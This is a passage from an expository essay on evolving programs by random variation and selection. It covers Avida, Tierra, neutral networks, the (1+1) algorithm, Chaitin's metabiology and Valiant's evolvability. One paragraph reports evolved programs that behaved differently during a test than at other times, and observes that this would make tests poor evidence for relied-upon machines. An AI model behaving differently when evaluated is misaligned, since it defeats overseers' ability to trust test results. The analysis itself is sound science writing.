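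The planted bugs allow a rough estimate of how often a random change helps. Each of the 11 programs in that experiment had five bugs, and 207 of the 55,000 neutral variants, or about one in 270, repaired at least one. Since only about a third of random changes to source code were neutral, perhaps one random change in 800 was a repair. That rate is high, but these programs had known faults to repair. When Schulte and colleagues planted up to 15 bugs in one program, the number repaired rose almost in proportion to the number planted. This is consistent with Fisher's model, in which a design far from its best form has more room for improvement.

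The variants repaired only 12 of the 55 bugs, and testing up to 20,000 variants per program instead of 5,000 did not help. One unrepaired bug was a call to the wrong function. A single mutation could repair it only if a call to the right function, with the right inputs, already existed elsewhere in the program. Such bugs may need several changes, and a program that breaks after the first change will not receive the others.

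### Networks of working designs

Neutral changes can lead from one useful change to the next while the program keeps working. Suppose an improvement needs a second, slightly altered copy of a line. If an extra copy is harmless, one mutation can make it and another can alter it many generations later. If the extra copy breaks the program, both mutations have to happen together. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, that happens on average once in 100 million attempts.

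Designs connected by neutral changes form a *neutral network*. A population can drift through the network without losing what it can do, and each new design it reaches has different variants one mutation away. Some of these variants may be improvements that no single change to the original design could have produced.

Schulte and colleagues explored such a network with an insertion sort of 175 machine instructions. They mutated it, kept 100 variants that still passed the tests, mutated those, and repeated the process until they had 100 programs that still sorted, each 250 mutations away from the original. The programs had also become more tolerant of further mutations. Variants with many neutral neighbours are more likely to leave offspring that pass, so the population tends to move toward the well-connected parts of the network. Useless extra instructions explained some of the added tolerance,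 but tolerance rose slightly even when no variant could be longer than the original.

This experiment helps answer Schützenberger's question about the chance of finding a path. If one change in four is neutral, the chance that 250 random changes will all be neutral is about 10<sup>−150</sup>, so a program that keeps every change would almost certainly jam. If something discards each failure and tries again from the last working version, 250 neutral changes take only about 1,000 attempts.

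All of these programs did the same job as the original, and changing a program step by step while keeping it working does not necessarily lead to a better one. Schulte and colleagues review research with mixed results on how much neutral drift helps. It seems to have helped in evolving digital circuits, but in a study of robot movement, periods of neutral change did not measurably increase the ability to evolve. The results with planted bugs are more encouraging. About 88 percent of the repairs changed code more than five lines away from the bug, so a fault often has many possible remedies.

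### Features that make a design tolerant

A program's language has a large effect on how many changes the program can survive. Ofria, Adami and Collier (2002), in *Design of Evolvable Computer Languages*, tested a version of redcode, an older language for self-copying programs. More than 99.7 percent of the mutations in code that ran were harmful. None of their 100 populations had a helpful mutation after the first 70 generations, though each ran for at least 2,000.

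Tom Ray blamed redcode's two-part instructions for the harm done by random changes. An instruction such as "jump 14" combines an action with a number, and a random change to one part seldom makes sense with the other. Inserting a line can also make the jump land in the wrong place. The instructions in Ray's Tierra had no separate numbers. A program marked the destination of a jump with a pattern of instructions that did nothing, and the jump searched for that pattern, so it could still find its destination after a line was inserted.

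Ofria and colleagues then compared five sets of instructions in Avida. Programs without the do-nothing patterns adapted poorly, partly because they could seldom change length. Adding one instruction that reports the program's own length made insertions and deletions less harmful, and programs in 96 of 100 runs came to rely on it. A set of 84 instructions, most of them variants of the standard 28, led to slower adaptation.

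The human-written standard ancestor program tolerated only 0.5 percent of mutations, but its descendants evolved to tolerate more. So Levins was at least partly right that evolution can improve the match between text and behaviour. However, people had designed the language and already removed the worst sources of fragility.

Redundancy helps when it provides a backup. A program that checks for the same error twice can lose one check and still catch the error, and the duplicate symbols that Baugh and McMullin suggested for a decoding table would help in the same way. Unused code provides no such backup. Adding 900 unused instructions to a program with 100 working ones makes at least 90 percent of mutations neutral, but if the copier makes the same number of errors per instruction, the working part suffers as many as before. The longer program also takes more time to copy. Avida programs that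 could easily change their length shed spare code, which lowered their measured tolerance of mutations but gave them an early advantage in adapting.

Modularity, the division of a design into largely separate parts, limits how far damage can spread. A change inside one module does not affect the others as long as the module still gives them the right results. Waddington's meaningful blocks limit damage in this way.

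Modularity does little to make random changes helpful in Fisher's model. If the 100 traits are divided into ten modules of ten, each mutation affects only one module, and every module is equally far from its best form, a step of 0.2 still helps about one time in six. The step disturbs fewer traits, but its module also has less distance left to cover, and the two effects cancel out. If all the remaining distance is in a single module, a step of 0.2 in that module helps about 38 percent of the time. But only one random mutation in ten affects that module, so fewer than 4 percent of all mutations help. A designer who knows which module is at fault can make all the changes there.

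## How selection turns rare gains into lasting improvement

If one random change in 1,000 improves a machine, a designer who makes a single change will almost certainly be disappointed. But the designer could make many copies, change each one at random and test them all. If each change has probability *p* of helping, the chance that at least one of *N* copies is better than the original is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

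With *p* = 0.001:

| Changed copies tested | Chance of at least one improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

Selection can improve a machine even when the average change is very harmful. Suppose that a helpful change raises a machine's score by 1 percent and that the other changes halve it on average. Someone who accepted 100 changes in a row would expect to end with about 10<sup>−30</sup> of the original score. Someone who tested 3,000 changed copies per round, and kept the current machine unless a copy scored higher, would collect about 95 gains in 100 rounds and multiply the score by about 2.6. That takes 300,000 tests, so the method is practical only where each test takes little time and few resources.

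As Fisher's model predicts, helpful changes also become rarer as a design approaches its best form. Once only one change in 100,000 helps, a round of 3,000 tests has a 3 percent chance of finding an improvement.

### What it takes to keep a gain

The designer needs spare copies, because nearly every test destroys something. The test also has to be very reliable when improvements are rare. Among 3,000 variants, about three are real improvements. If the test wrongly passes 1 percent of the rest, about 30 duds pass too, and only one in 11 of the variants that pass is a real improvement. Testing those variants again cuts the expected number of duds to about 0.3, if the two tests' errors are independent.

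A gain must also be heritable, which in von Neumann's scheme means it has to be in the description. The rate of copying errors must stay below Eigen's threshold. When machines reproduce on their own, nobody picks the best of 3,000, and most slight improvements die out by chance, so the same one may have to arise many times before it spreads. Finally, something has to preserve the intermediate steps, because several changes that help only in combination almost never arise together.

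### The evolution of EQU

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested how much these intermediate steps matter. The study used Avida because it could record every ancestor of a successful program.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program. Fifteen of the instructions copied the program, and the other 35 did nothing. Each time a program copied an instruction, it had a 0.25 percent chance of writing a different one of the language's 26 instructions. Each copy of the program also had a 5 percent chance of gaining an instruction and a 5 percent chance of losing one. Each new program overwrote its parent or a neighbour. The experiment lasted nearly 16,000 generations, counting a generation as the time the original program took to reproduce.

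Programs got more processor time if they read 32-bit numbers, applied a logic function to them and printed the result. The only logic instruction in the language was "nand", which gives 0 where both inputs have a 1 and 1 everywhere else. Programs had to build every other function by combining nands with instructions for moving numbers around. The hardest function was EQU, short for "equals", which gives 1 wherever two inputs agree. It needs at least five nands, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

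| Function | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 |
| AND, OR-NOT | 4 |
| OR, AND-NOT | 8 |
| NOR, XOR | 16 |
| EQU | 32 |

These rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine functions gets 2<sup>25</sup>, or about 34 million, times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. But a program gets no credit for a function if even one bit out of 32 is wrong.

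Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

| Rewards | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine functions | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row covers all 36 ways of leaving out one or two simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every case, so no simpler function or pair of them was essential. The drop from 46 to 34 percent was small enough that it could be due to chance.

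The populations in the last row failed even though they tried an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the populations that could earn every reward. They failed because nothing preserved the simpler functions from which EQU could be built.

In one successful lineage, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 destroyed the function. Twenty-two of those 35 also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but that mutation depended on more than two dozen earlier ones. Across the 23 successful populations, EQU appeared after 51 to 721 mutational steps, although 16 well-chosen mutations would have been enough.

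Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding useful steps on the way to EQU. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks random changes can never build something intricate, but it is less helpful to a designer, who has to supply the rewards. *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, which reviews this work, notes that the researchers engineered the drive toward complexity into Avida through the nine rewards. Still, they did not have to know the path in advance, because they rewarded nearly every logic function of one or two inputs and let the populations find their own combinations.

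Rewarding simpler tasks can work where partial credit on a hard task fails. In the Z80 soup, Cicala and colleagues found that isolated populations given a single complex polynomial consistently failed to solve it, even with explicit rewards for incremental improvement. Programs reliably solved complex polynomials when niches with different polynomials were linked, with about one interaction in 20 drawing its partner from the whole population instead of from nearby. Solutions to simple polynomials could then spread and become starting points for harder ones. A working solution to a simpler problem often has parts that the harder one needs, whereas a program whose output is numerically close to the right answer may share nothing with a correct program.

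### Steps that make things worse

In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced to EQU, 45 of the first 111 steps raised fitness, 48 were neutral and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3 percent and may have been carried along by better mutations that followed soon after, but two cut it by more than half.

One of those two, at step 110, destroyed the program's ability to perform NAND. Only two programs ever had that version of the code. The next mutation in the lineage produced EQU, and when the researchers undid the mutation at step 110, the program could no longer perform EQU. In three of the 23 successful populations, the first program to perform EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

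These cases don't prove that harmful mutations matter in the long run, since the populations might have reached EQU by another route. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) therefore compared normal populations with populations in which harmful mutations could not occur.

Covert's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, describes the method. Whenever an Avida program produced a mutated offspring, the computer first ran the offspring in isolation and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, the computer either reversed it or kept trying other random mutations until it found an acceptable one. Each version of the experiment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, ran for about 45,000 generations, and rewarded the same nine functions.

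The normal populations ended up significantly fitter, and their harmful mutations had helped them evolve complex functions. Both ways of blocking harmful mutations have side effects. Reversing the mutations lowers their total number, and replacing them produces more lethal ones. But the restricted populations did worse with either method, so these side effects probably don't explain the result. At least one population in each restricted group matched the fittest normal ones, so paths without harmful steps existed, but populations found them less often.

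When Covert blocked both harmful and neutral mutations, leaving only beneficial ones, the populations hardly adapted. When only neutral mutations were blocked, populations partly made up for the loss through pairs of mutations in which the second compensated for the harm done by the first.

Harmful mutations that later became useful were extremely rare. By a rough count, the 50 normal populations went through more than five billion mutations. Among these, Covert found 36 harmful ones that a later mutation had turned into an advantage, and only 11 of the 36 were necessary for further evolution. In one lineage, the harmful mutation removed a change to the copying loop that had made the program slightly faster but had made EQU difficult, if not impossible, to reach.

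The benefit also shrank or disappeared when the researchers raised or lowered the mutation rate substantially. At a low rate, selection presumably removes most harmful mutations before a second mutation can rescue them.

A designer who always keeps only the best of 3,000 variants is in much the same position as Covert's restricted populations. Keeping some inferior variants for a few more rounds uses up tests, but it gives them time to acquire the second change. Some self-improving AI systems keep archives of older agents for a similar reason.

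### Selection keeps only what it tests

Suppose a designer improves the twelve-line sorting program by random changes and always tests it on lists of ten numbers. A mutation that turns "make *n* passes" into "make nine passes" will get through every test, because nine passes are enough to sort ten numbers. But the mutated program can fail to sort a list of eleven. Both versions get the same test results, so chance determines which one survives.

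Tom Ray's Tierra had no task of this kind. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, argued that selection by a rule fixed in advance could never be as creative as natural selection among programs free to exploit one another. He started with an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. When memory filled up, a "reaper" removed programs, mostly old ones and those that made errors.

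Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions of running time. Ray explained how a single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The original program marks its copying code with one pattern of do-nothing instructions and its own end with another. If a flipped bit makes the first pattern identical to the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and leaves the copying code out of its offspring. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it can search for the missing pattern in a neighbour and run the neighbour's copying code.

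| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself |
| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the first parasites die out around it |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and makes parasites copy it too |
| Social program | 61 | Needs a similar program next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Intercepts control as it passes between social programs |

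In later runs, some programs that could copy themselves without help became even shorter. Ray's follow-up, *Evolutionary Optimization* (1995), reports one with 22 instructions that reproduced in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. Like the "copy five lines" mutant, it reproduced well but did nothing else useful.

The programs shrank because Tierra gave each one the same amount of processor time per turn, so short programs could copy themselves in fewer turns. When Ray instead made processor time proportional to length, the programs stayed near 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions, then jumped abruptly to between 400 and 800. When he favoured long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. The rule for sharing processor time was therefore a fitness measure, although nobody had written it as one.

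In two of Ray's communities, the dominant programs grew from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400 while the mutation rate stayed the same, and both communities soon died out. Ray suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately, as one would expect from Eigen's threshold.

Functions that are not rewarded usually decay. In the lineage that Lenski and colleagues examined, EQU depended on 35 instructions, each with a 0.25 percent chance of changing when copied. If any change to these instructions destroys EQU, the function's chance of surviving one copying is 0.9975<sup>35</sup>, or about 92 percent. Without a reward, half of the lines of descent would lose EQU within eight generations, and only about one in 6,000 would still have it after 100. In the experiment, EQU lasted to the end because its reward was so large that programs with a broken version could not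 compete.

When Avida programs that could perform many functions evolved in a world that rewarded only EQU, they often lost the others, but how much they lost depended greatly on the starting program. One possible reason is that an unrewarded function can survive if it shares instructions with a rewarded one. Sharing instructions can also destroy a function that still earns a reward. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it broke at least one simpler function.

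Programs can also evolve to behave differently during a test. Cicala and colleagues made a program less likely to interact with others the more steps it took to solve its polynomial. Programs evolved that took one path through their code during the test and another during interactions, which kept the test short. This was a reasonable way to save steps in their soup, but in a machine that people rely on, the same ability would make test results poor evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

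### Local peaks and plateaus

Tierra did not usually produce the 22-instruction program. Runs that differed only in their random numbers got stuck at different lengths, including 27 and 30 instructions, and running them much longer didn't help. The programs had reached *local peaks*, designs that no small change improves even though better designs exist. Ray found that a higher mutation rate produced shorter programs sooner, up to about one mutation for every four programs per generation. When every program or every second program mutated, the populations became unstable and often died out.

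Some searches are much less likely to get stuck. In 2024 the physicist Stephen Wolfram published a minimal model of evolution based on one-dimensional cellular automata. Each automaton starts from a single coloured cell and grows a pattern according to its rule. A rule's fitness is the number of steps before its pattern dies out, and patterns that never die out don't count. Wolfram randomly changed one entry in the rule at a time and kept the change if the new pattern lasted at least as long as the old one.

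The lifetimes kept increasing in sudden jumps, separated by long periods of neutral change. Different runs arrived at different patterns, many so intricate that it is hard to say how they work. According to Wolfram, even very simple rules can behave in complicated ways, so there are many unplanned ways to last a little longer. The goal also makes the search easier because any longer lifetime counts as progress, whereas the populations rewarded only for EQU got no reward until they had a complete solution.

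Even this progress must end if the rule has a fixed size. With three colours and a rule that depends on a cell and its two neighbours, there are at most 3<sup>27</sup>, or about 7.6 trillion, rules, so there is a longest finite lifetime among them. A von Neumann machine has no such limit because its description can keep growing, but that alone doesn't show that selection would produce further improvements.

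### Does improvement ever become open-ended?

Researchers call evolution *open-ended* if it keeps producing new and more complex things. According to *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, no artificial system had achieved this by 2014. Every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which only neutral variants appeared. Larger populations and longer runs might help, but the chapter attributes the problem more to the design of these worlds. For example, the environment was usually passive, and programs could interact only in the few ways their language allowed.

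It is hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded since, because people disagree about what would count. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition of open-ended evolution, and that some proposed measures make sense only in Avida. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, argues that people disagree because most definitions require researchers to decide beforehand what they will measure, but an open-ended system produces kinds of novelty that nobody fully anticipated.

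Some recent work measures complexity by size. Horiguchi and Sayama (2026), in *Hash Chemistry*, review a family of models in which patterns of any size compete. Each pattern's score comes from a hash function, which turns any pattern into an essentially arbitrary number. In the grid version, the computer picks two patterns, and the one with the higher score copies itself over the other, with occasional mutations. There are far more possible large patterns than small ones, so new variants are always available as patterns grow. Horiguchi and Sayama report continuous adaptation and unbounded growth in pattern size.

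A finite run can show only that growth has not stopped yet, and the grid in their standard experiments holds only 10,000 cells. A larger pattern is also not necessarily more capable. In Tierra, Ray found a 36-instruction program with a more complex copying loop than its 80-instruction ancestor. It copied three instructions on each pass instead of one, a technique human programmers also use. Ray cites this in *Increasing Complexity* (1995) as an example of evolution producing intricate design.

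The computer picks competitors by choosing two occupied cells at random, which also favours size because a pattern with more cells takes part in more contests. On much larger grids, this feedback can run away until size dominates everything else. This is some evidence that bigger worlds alone would not produce richer evolution, though it comes from only one kind of model.

Other changes to the rules did make evolution more varied. Horiguchi and Sayama restricted competition to nearby patterns and sometimes scored the two competitors as a pair instead of separately. With global competition and separate scores, one type of pattern usually took over the whole grid. Local competition let different types dominate in different places, and scoring about 40 percent of contests as pairs produced the most new types. When every contest was scored that way, the patterns stayed small and simple, probably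 because no pattern was consistently better than the others.

An endless supply of new patterns does not guarantee steady progress. If the scores are arbitrary, the *n*th pattern has a 1 in *n* chance of beating all the earlier ones, so the first million patterns would set about 14 records and the next 999 million only about seven more.

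## How fast random variation can improve a machine

The Avida experiments showed that random variation and selection can build something complex, but they show little about how the time needed grows with the size of a machine. Mathematicians have had to simplify the machine's description, the changes to it and the test in order to prove anything about speed.

### Flipping bits at random

The simplest case is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one offspring. The description is a string of *n* bits. In each round the algorithm copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and keeps the copy if it scores no worse than the original.

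Suppose that the score is the number of correct bits, and *s* bits are still wrong. The copy is better if one of the wrong bits flips and nothing else does, which has probability

*s* × (1/*n*) × (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≥ *s* / (e*n*).

The next improvement therefore takes at most e*n*/*s* tries on average. Adding up the waits for every value of *s* gives

e*n*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) ≈ e*n* ln *n*,

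or about 19,000 tries for *n* = 1,000. This is slightly too high, since other helpful changes also occur. If we ignore small terms, the bounds in *General Drift Analysis with Tail Bounds* (2013) put the average between 11,000 and 18,600. The last wrong bit alone takes about 2,700 tries, more than it takes to get from 500 wrong bits to 250.

Now suppose that one string scores 1 and all the others score 0. Until the algorithm hits the target, every copy scores the same as its parent, so the algorithm accepts them all and changes the string at random. Reaching the target takes on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> tries on average, or about 10<sup>301</sup> for *n* = 1,000. Only the score has changed from the previous case, not the mutations. The Avida populations that could earn a reward only for EQU had a similar problem.

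The first result doesn't require every bit to count equally. Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that the time is about the same for any score that adds up a positive weight for each correct bit, even if one bit outweighs all the later ones combined. If a copy has *c* flipped bits on average, the time is about (e<sup>*c*</sup>/*c*) *n* ln *n*:

| Average flips per copy | Tries for *n* = 1,000 |
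|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 19,000 |
| 2 | 26,000 |
| 5 | 205,000 |
| 10 | 15 million |

One flip per copy is best, which agrees with the earlier rough calculation for finding improvements. Witt also proved that no other method based only on independent random flips is appreciably faster on these scores, however it manages its population. (A method that flips the bits in a fixed order falls outside this theorem.)

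*All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (2026) proves that for other scores, the best mutation rate can be as close as you like to any value between 0 and 1, even when only one string has the best score. This includes rates near 1/2, where a copy keeps almost no information from its parent.

A changing test can also make mutation more dangerous. Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi (2026), in *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments*, studied scores in which the weight of each bit changes at random every round. The best string stays the same, but a copy can score higher by fixing one heavily weighted bit while breaking several others, and those others may carry the most weight in the next round. For a string of *n* bits, the search still takes on the order of *n* log *n* tries if the mutation rate is below a critical value, but the number of tries grows exponentially with *n*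 if the rate is above it.

### Too much mutation for the strength of selection

With a fixed test, the (1+1) algorithm never gets worse, because a parent stays until something at least as good replaces it. In many populations, the parents die and an improvement survives only in their copies. Per Kristian Lehre proved in 2010 that such populations can become exponentially slow if they mutate too much. Doerr's *Lower Bounds for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms via Negative Multiplicative Drift* (2020) gave a simpler proof with explicit numbers.

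Let α be the largest average number of offspring that selection gives any one string per generation, and χ the average number of flipped bits per copy. By the same arithmetic as for Eigen's error threshold, even the most successful string leaves fewer than one perfect copy of itself on average if

αe<sup>−χ</sup> < 1, or equivalently χ > ln α.

When χ exceeds ln α by a fixed margin, the expected time to find a single best string grows exponentially with *n*. Too much mutation therefore makes a good description hard to find as well as hard to preserve.

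Doerr gives an example with 500 bits and an average of one flip per copy, in which the better half of the offspring become the next parents. This makes α 2, so χ = 1 is above the limit of 0.69. The population needs more than 13 million tests on average to find the best string, for any population size and scoring rule. If the score counts correct bits, the (1+1) algorithm needs only about 8,400. Doerr's bound comes entirely from the last 11 wrong bits, where mutations break correct bits faster than selection can preserve the repairs. Keeping the best third of the offspring would raise α to 3 and remove this obstacle.

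Stronger selection can also be harmful. *On the Impact of Mutation-Selection Balance on the Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Lehre and Yao, 2010) proves this with a specially built score, which counts the 1s at the start of a string, except that the best strings are hidden part of the way along. A population settles where selection adds leading 1s as fast as mutation destroys them, and it finds the best strings efficiently only if it settles near them. If they lie about halfway along and each copy has half a flip on average, the search takes polynomial time when the top-ranked string leaves about 1.28 offspring on average, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. With fewer offspring, or with more than about 1.57, it takes exponential time. The paper does not analyse the range between. Few real problems will be this sensitive to the balance of mutation and selection,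 but the example shows that no single balance works for every problem.

### Chaitin's programs that mutate programs

A string of fixed length can improve only so far. Gregory Chaitin, a founder of algorithmic information theory, wanted a model in which improvement never has to stop. He calls this approach metabiology in *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010). An organism is a program that computes a whole number, and a bigger number means higher fitness. A mutation is a program that takes the organism as input and produces a new organism. A mutation of *m* bits has probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. The new organism replaces the old one if it computes a bigger number.

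Chaitin measures progress by the busy beaver function BB(*N*), the largest number that a program of at most *N* bits can compute. This function eventually outgrows any function that a program can compute. To see why, suppose that a program could compute a function *f* that was always at least as large as BB. A slightly longer program could then compute *f*(*N*) + 1. It would need a fixed number of bits plus roughly log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits to specify *N*, which totals fewer than *N* bits when *N* is large. So BB(*N*) would be at least *f*(*N*) + 1, a contradiction. No fixed method of computing bigger numbers can keep up with BB, so an organism always has room to improve.

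Exhaustive search reaches BB(*N*) in about 2<sup>*N*</sup> tries. A mutation that ignores the current organism and writes out the best *N*-bit program is about *N* bits long, so it comes up about once in 2<sup>*N*</sup> tries.

An intelligent designer can use the first *N* bits of Ω, the probability that a random program halts, to compute a number about as large as BB(*N*). The designer runs all programs in parallel until those that have halted account for the probability given by those *N* bits. Any program of up to *N* bits that is still running will never halt, because halting would push the total above Ω.

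Chaitin therefore considers organisms that contain an estimate of Ω that is too low, and mutations M<sub>*k*</sub> that add 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> to the estimate. If the new estimate is too high, the new organism never halts and the old one stays. The designer tries M<sub>1</sub>, M<sub>2</sub>, M<sub>3</sub> and so on in order. In simplified form, if Ω were 0.70:

| Mutation | New estimate | Result |
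|---|---|---|
| Add 1/2 | 0.5 | Halts; keep it |
| Add 1/4 | 0.75 | Never halts; go back to 0.5 |
| Add 1/8 | 0.625 | Halts; keep it |
| Add 1/16 | 0.6875 | Halts; keep it |

Each try settles one binary digit, so *N* digits take *N* tries.

Random evolution has to wait for the same mutations to come up in the right order. Since M<sub>*k*</sub> differs from the others only in the number *k*, it takes few bits to specify. Apart from a constant factor, it comes up at least once in about *k*(log *k*)<sup>1+ε</sup> tries, where ε can be any small positive number. Mutations that come up in the wrong order do no harm. The waits for M<sub>1</sub> to M<sub>*N*</sub> add up to about *N*<sup>2</sup>(log *N*)<sup>1+ε</sup>, which is between *N*<sup>2</sup> and *N*<sup>3</sup> when *N* is large. Without the constant factors:

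| *N* | Intelligent designer | Cumulative random evolution | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 400 to 8,000 | 1 million |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 to 1 million | 10<sup>30</sup> |

The figures for random evolution are upper limits. Chaitin did not prove that random evolution has to be slower than the designer, and he lists the question as an open problem.

### What Chaitin's result depends on

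The missing constants could be enormous. If the part that all the M<sub>*k*</sub> programs share takes 200 bits, each program comes up 2<sup>200</sup> (about 10<sup>60</sup>) times less often than the table assumes. Exhaustive search might then be faster than cumulative evolution for *N* = 100. The proof compares how the times grow, so it doesn't establish which method is faster for any particular *N*.

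Nobody can run the model as Chaitin describes it, because no program can decide in every case whether another program will halt. Chaitin assumes an oracle that can. He uses it to reject organisms that never halt, which he considers acceptable, and mutations that never finish, which he considers questionable. Every bit of Ω in his construction comes from the oracle's answers. A time limit would be a practical substitute, but an organism that has to halt within a million steps can't write a number of more than about a million digits.

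The mutations also do far more than a copying error can. M<sub>*k*</sub> runs the organism, works out an estimate of Ω from the number the organism computes, and writes a new program around a higher estimate, using nothing else from the old organism. In earlier work with mutations that changed only a few neighbouring bits, Chaitin could not prove that random evolution was any faster than exhaustive search. He calls the theory "at best" a "sketch of a possible direction".

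In a second model, Chaitin tried to get program structure to evolve. The organisms are programs built from nested loops, and those that compute faster-growing functions are fitter. He proved that the depth of nesting keeps increasing, because one possible mutation measures the current depth and writes a program with one more level. But this mutation already contains the method for adding a level, so the proof doesn't explain how such a method could arise from small errors.

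Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, built a version that a computer can run. Their organisms are square grids of bits, and fitness depends on how many bits differ from a target grid. They compared equally likely mutations with mutations biased toward simple grids, meaning grids that a short program could produce. The biased mutations reached structured targets in fewer tries, and the researchers expected this advantage to shrink as the target became more random. The bias favours simple grids whether or not they are fitter, so the variation is still random, and the bias speeds up the search only if the target is also simple.

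The comparison counts mutations, not computing time. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil left out the resources needed to calculate the biased probabilities, although they say this step takes more than any other. A designer would have to account for those resources before choosing this method.

The oracle may be hard to avoid if improvement must never stop. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) defines strong open-ended evolution as growth in complexity without large setbacks, as judged by measures that give random strings low complexity. It proves that a system can't have this property if a program can always work out when the system will be adapted to its environment. Chaitin's model has the property. The theorem doesn't exclude ordinary computer programs, since each step of a program can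 be computable while its long-term behaviour is undecidable.

### Valiant's evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours variation and selection can reach in polynomial time. In his model, an organism gives a yes-or-no response to every combination of *n* conditions, and each combination has an ideal response. The organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and the ideal ones, averaged over the combinations it is likely to meet.

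In each generation, a mutation program, which can be any efficient algorithm, produces a limited number of variants, and each is tested on a limited sample of conditions. Selection picks a variant that does clearly better than its parent or, if there is none, one that does about as well. Valiant calls a class of ideal behaviours *evolvable* if some mutation program can get as close as desired to any behaviour in the class, with high probability, in polynomial time.

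According to *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025), Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally likely, and that parities are not. A monotone conjunction answers yes if all of certain conditions hold, and a parity answers yes if an odd number of them do. Suppose that the ideal behaviour depends on conditions 1, 2 and 3:

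| Conditions the organism uses | Correct answers, conjunction | Correct answers, parity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 69% | 50% |
| 1 and 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 1 and 2 | 87.5% | 50% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% |

Selection can keep each step toward the ideal when the ideal is a conjunction, but not when it is a parity. An organism whose parity is one condition short does no better than a coin toss, so selection can't favor it over other wrong parities. With 100 conditions there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible parities, and random variation has to find the right one without any sign that a guess is close.

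Parities are easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives a linear equation, and slightly more than *n* random examples are usually enough to solve for the relevant conditions. In Valiant's model, selection uses only an average score, which leaves out this information.

According to *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational queries. Each query gives the learner an estimate of how well a function it chooses correlates with the ideal behaviour, without showing it individual examples. The proof that evolvable classes can be learned this way is fairly direct, because a learner can use queries to find out how each variant would perform and so imitate selection. To prove the converse, Feldman designed mutations so that the outcome of selection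 reveals the answers to the learner's queries.

The equivalence means that even very sophisticated mutations can't make parities evolvable. Chaitin's mutations are powerful too, but they succeed because the oracle shows whether each new estimate of Ω is too high. The score gives no comparable help to a mutation program searching for a parity.

Feldman's equivalence holds under several changes to the model. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that it still holds when the ideal behaviour drifts over time. Changing the scoring rule, by contrast, can affect what is evolvable. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Feldman reports that if organisms can give graded answers, some other scoring rules make more classes evolvable, though never fewer. Parities remain unevolvable even then, because a learner can't find them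 efficiently from average statistics of any kind.

Valiant's definition also requires only that a population get close to the ideal, not that it stay there. *Evolving a Vector Space with any Generating Set* (2017) points out that a poorly informed mutation program could reach a near-perfect organism and then jump to a much worse one. This is a serious gap for a machine that has to keep working.

### How much information selection can add

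A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information. Chaitin's designer gets a full bit from every answer, but the (1+1) algorithm needs about 19,000 answers to get 1,000 bits right. Choosing one variant out of 3,000 gives at most log<sub>2</sub> 3,000, or about 11.6 bits, and most of that information may serve only to keep the machine from getting worse.

Motoo Kimura used this kind of reasoning in 1961 to argue that a population gains at most one bit per generation if it doubles and then loses half its members. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) argues that his way of measuring information is flawed because the gain is larger the rarer a variant was before it spread, with no upper limit. A variant that starts as one in a million and takes over yields about 20 bits, and the same variant starting as one in a billion yields about 30.

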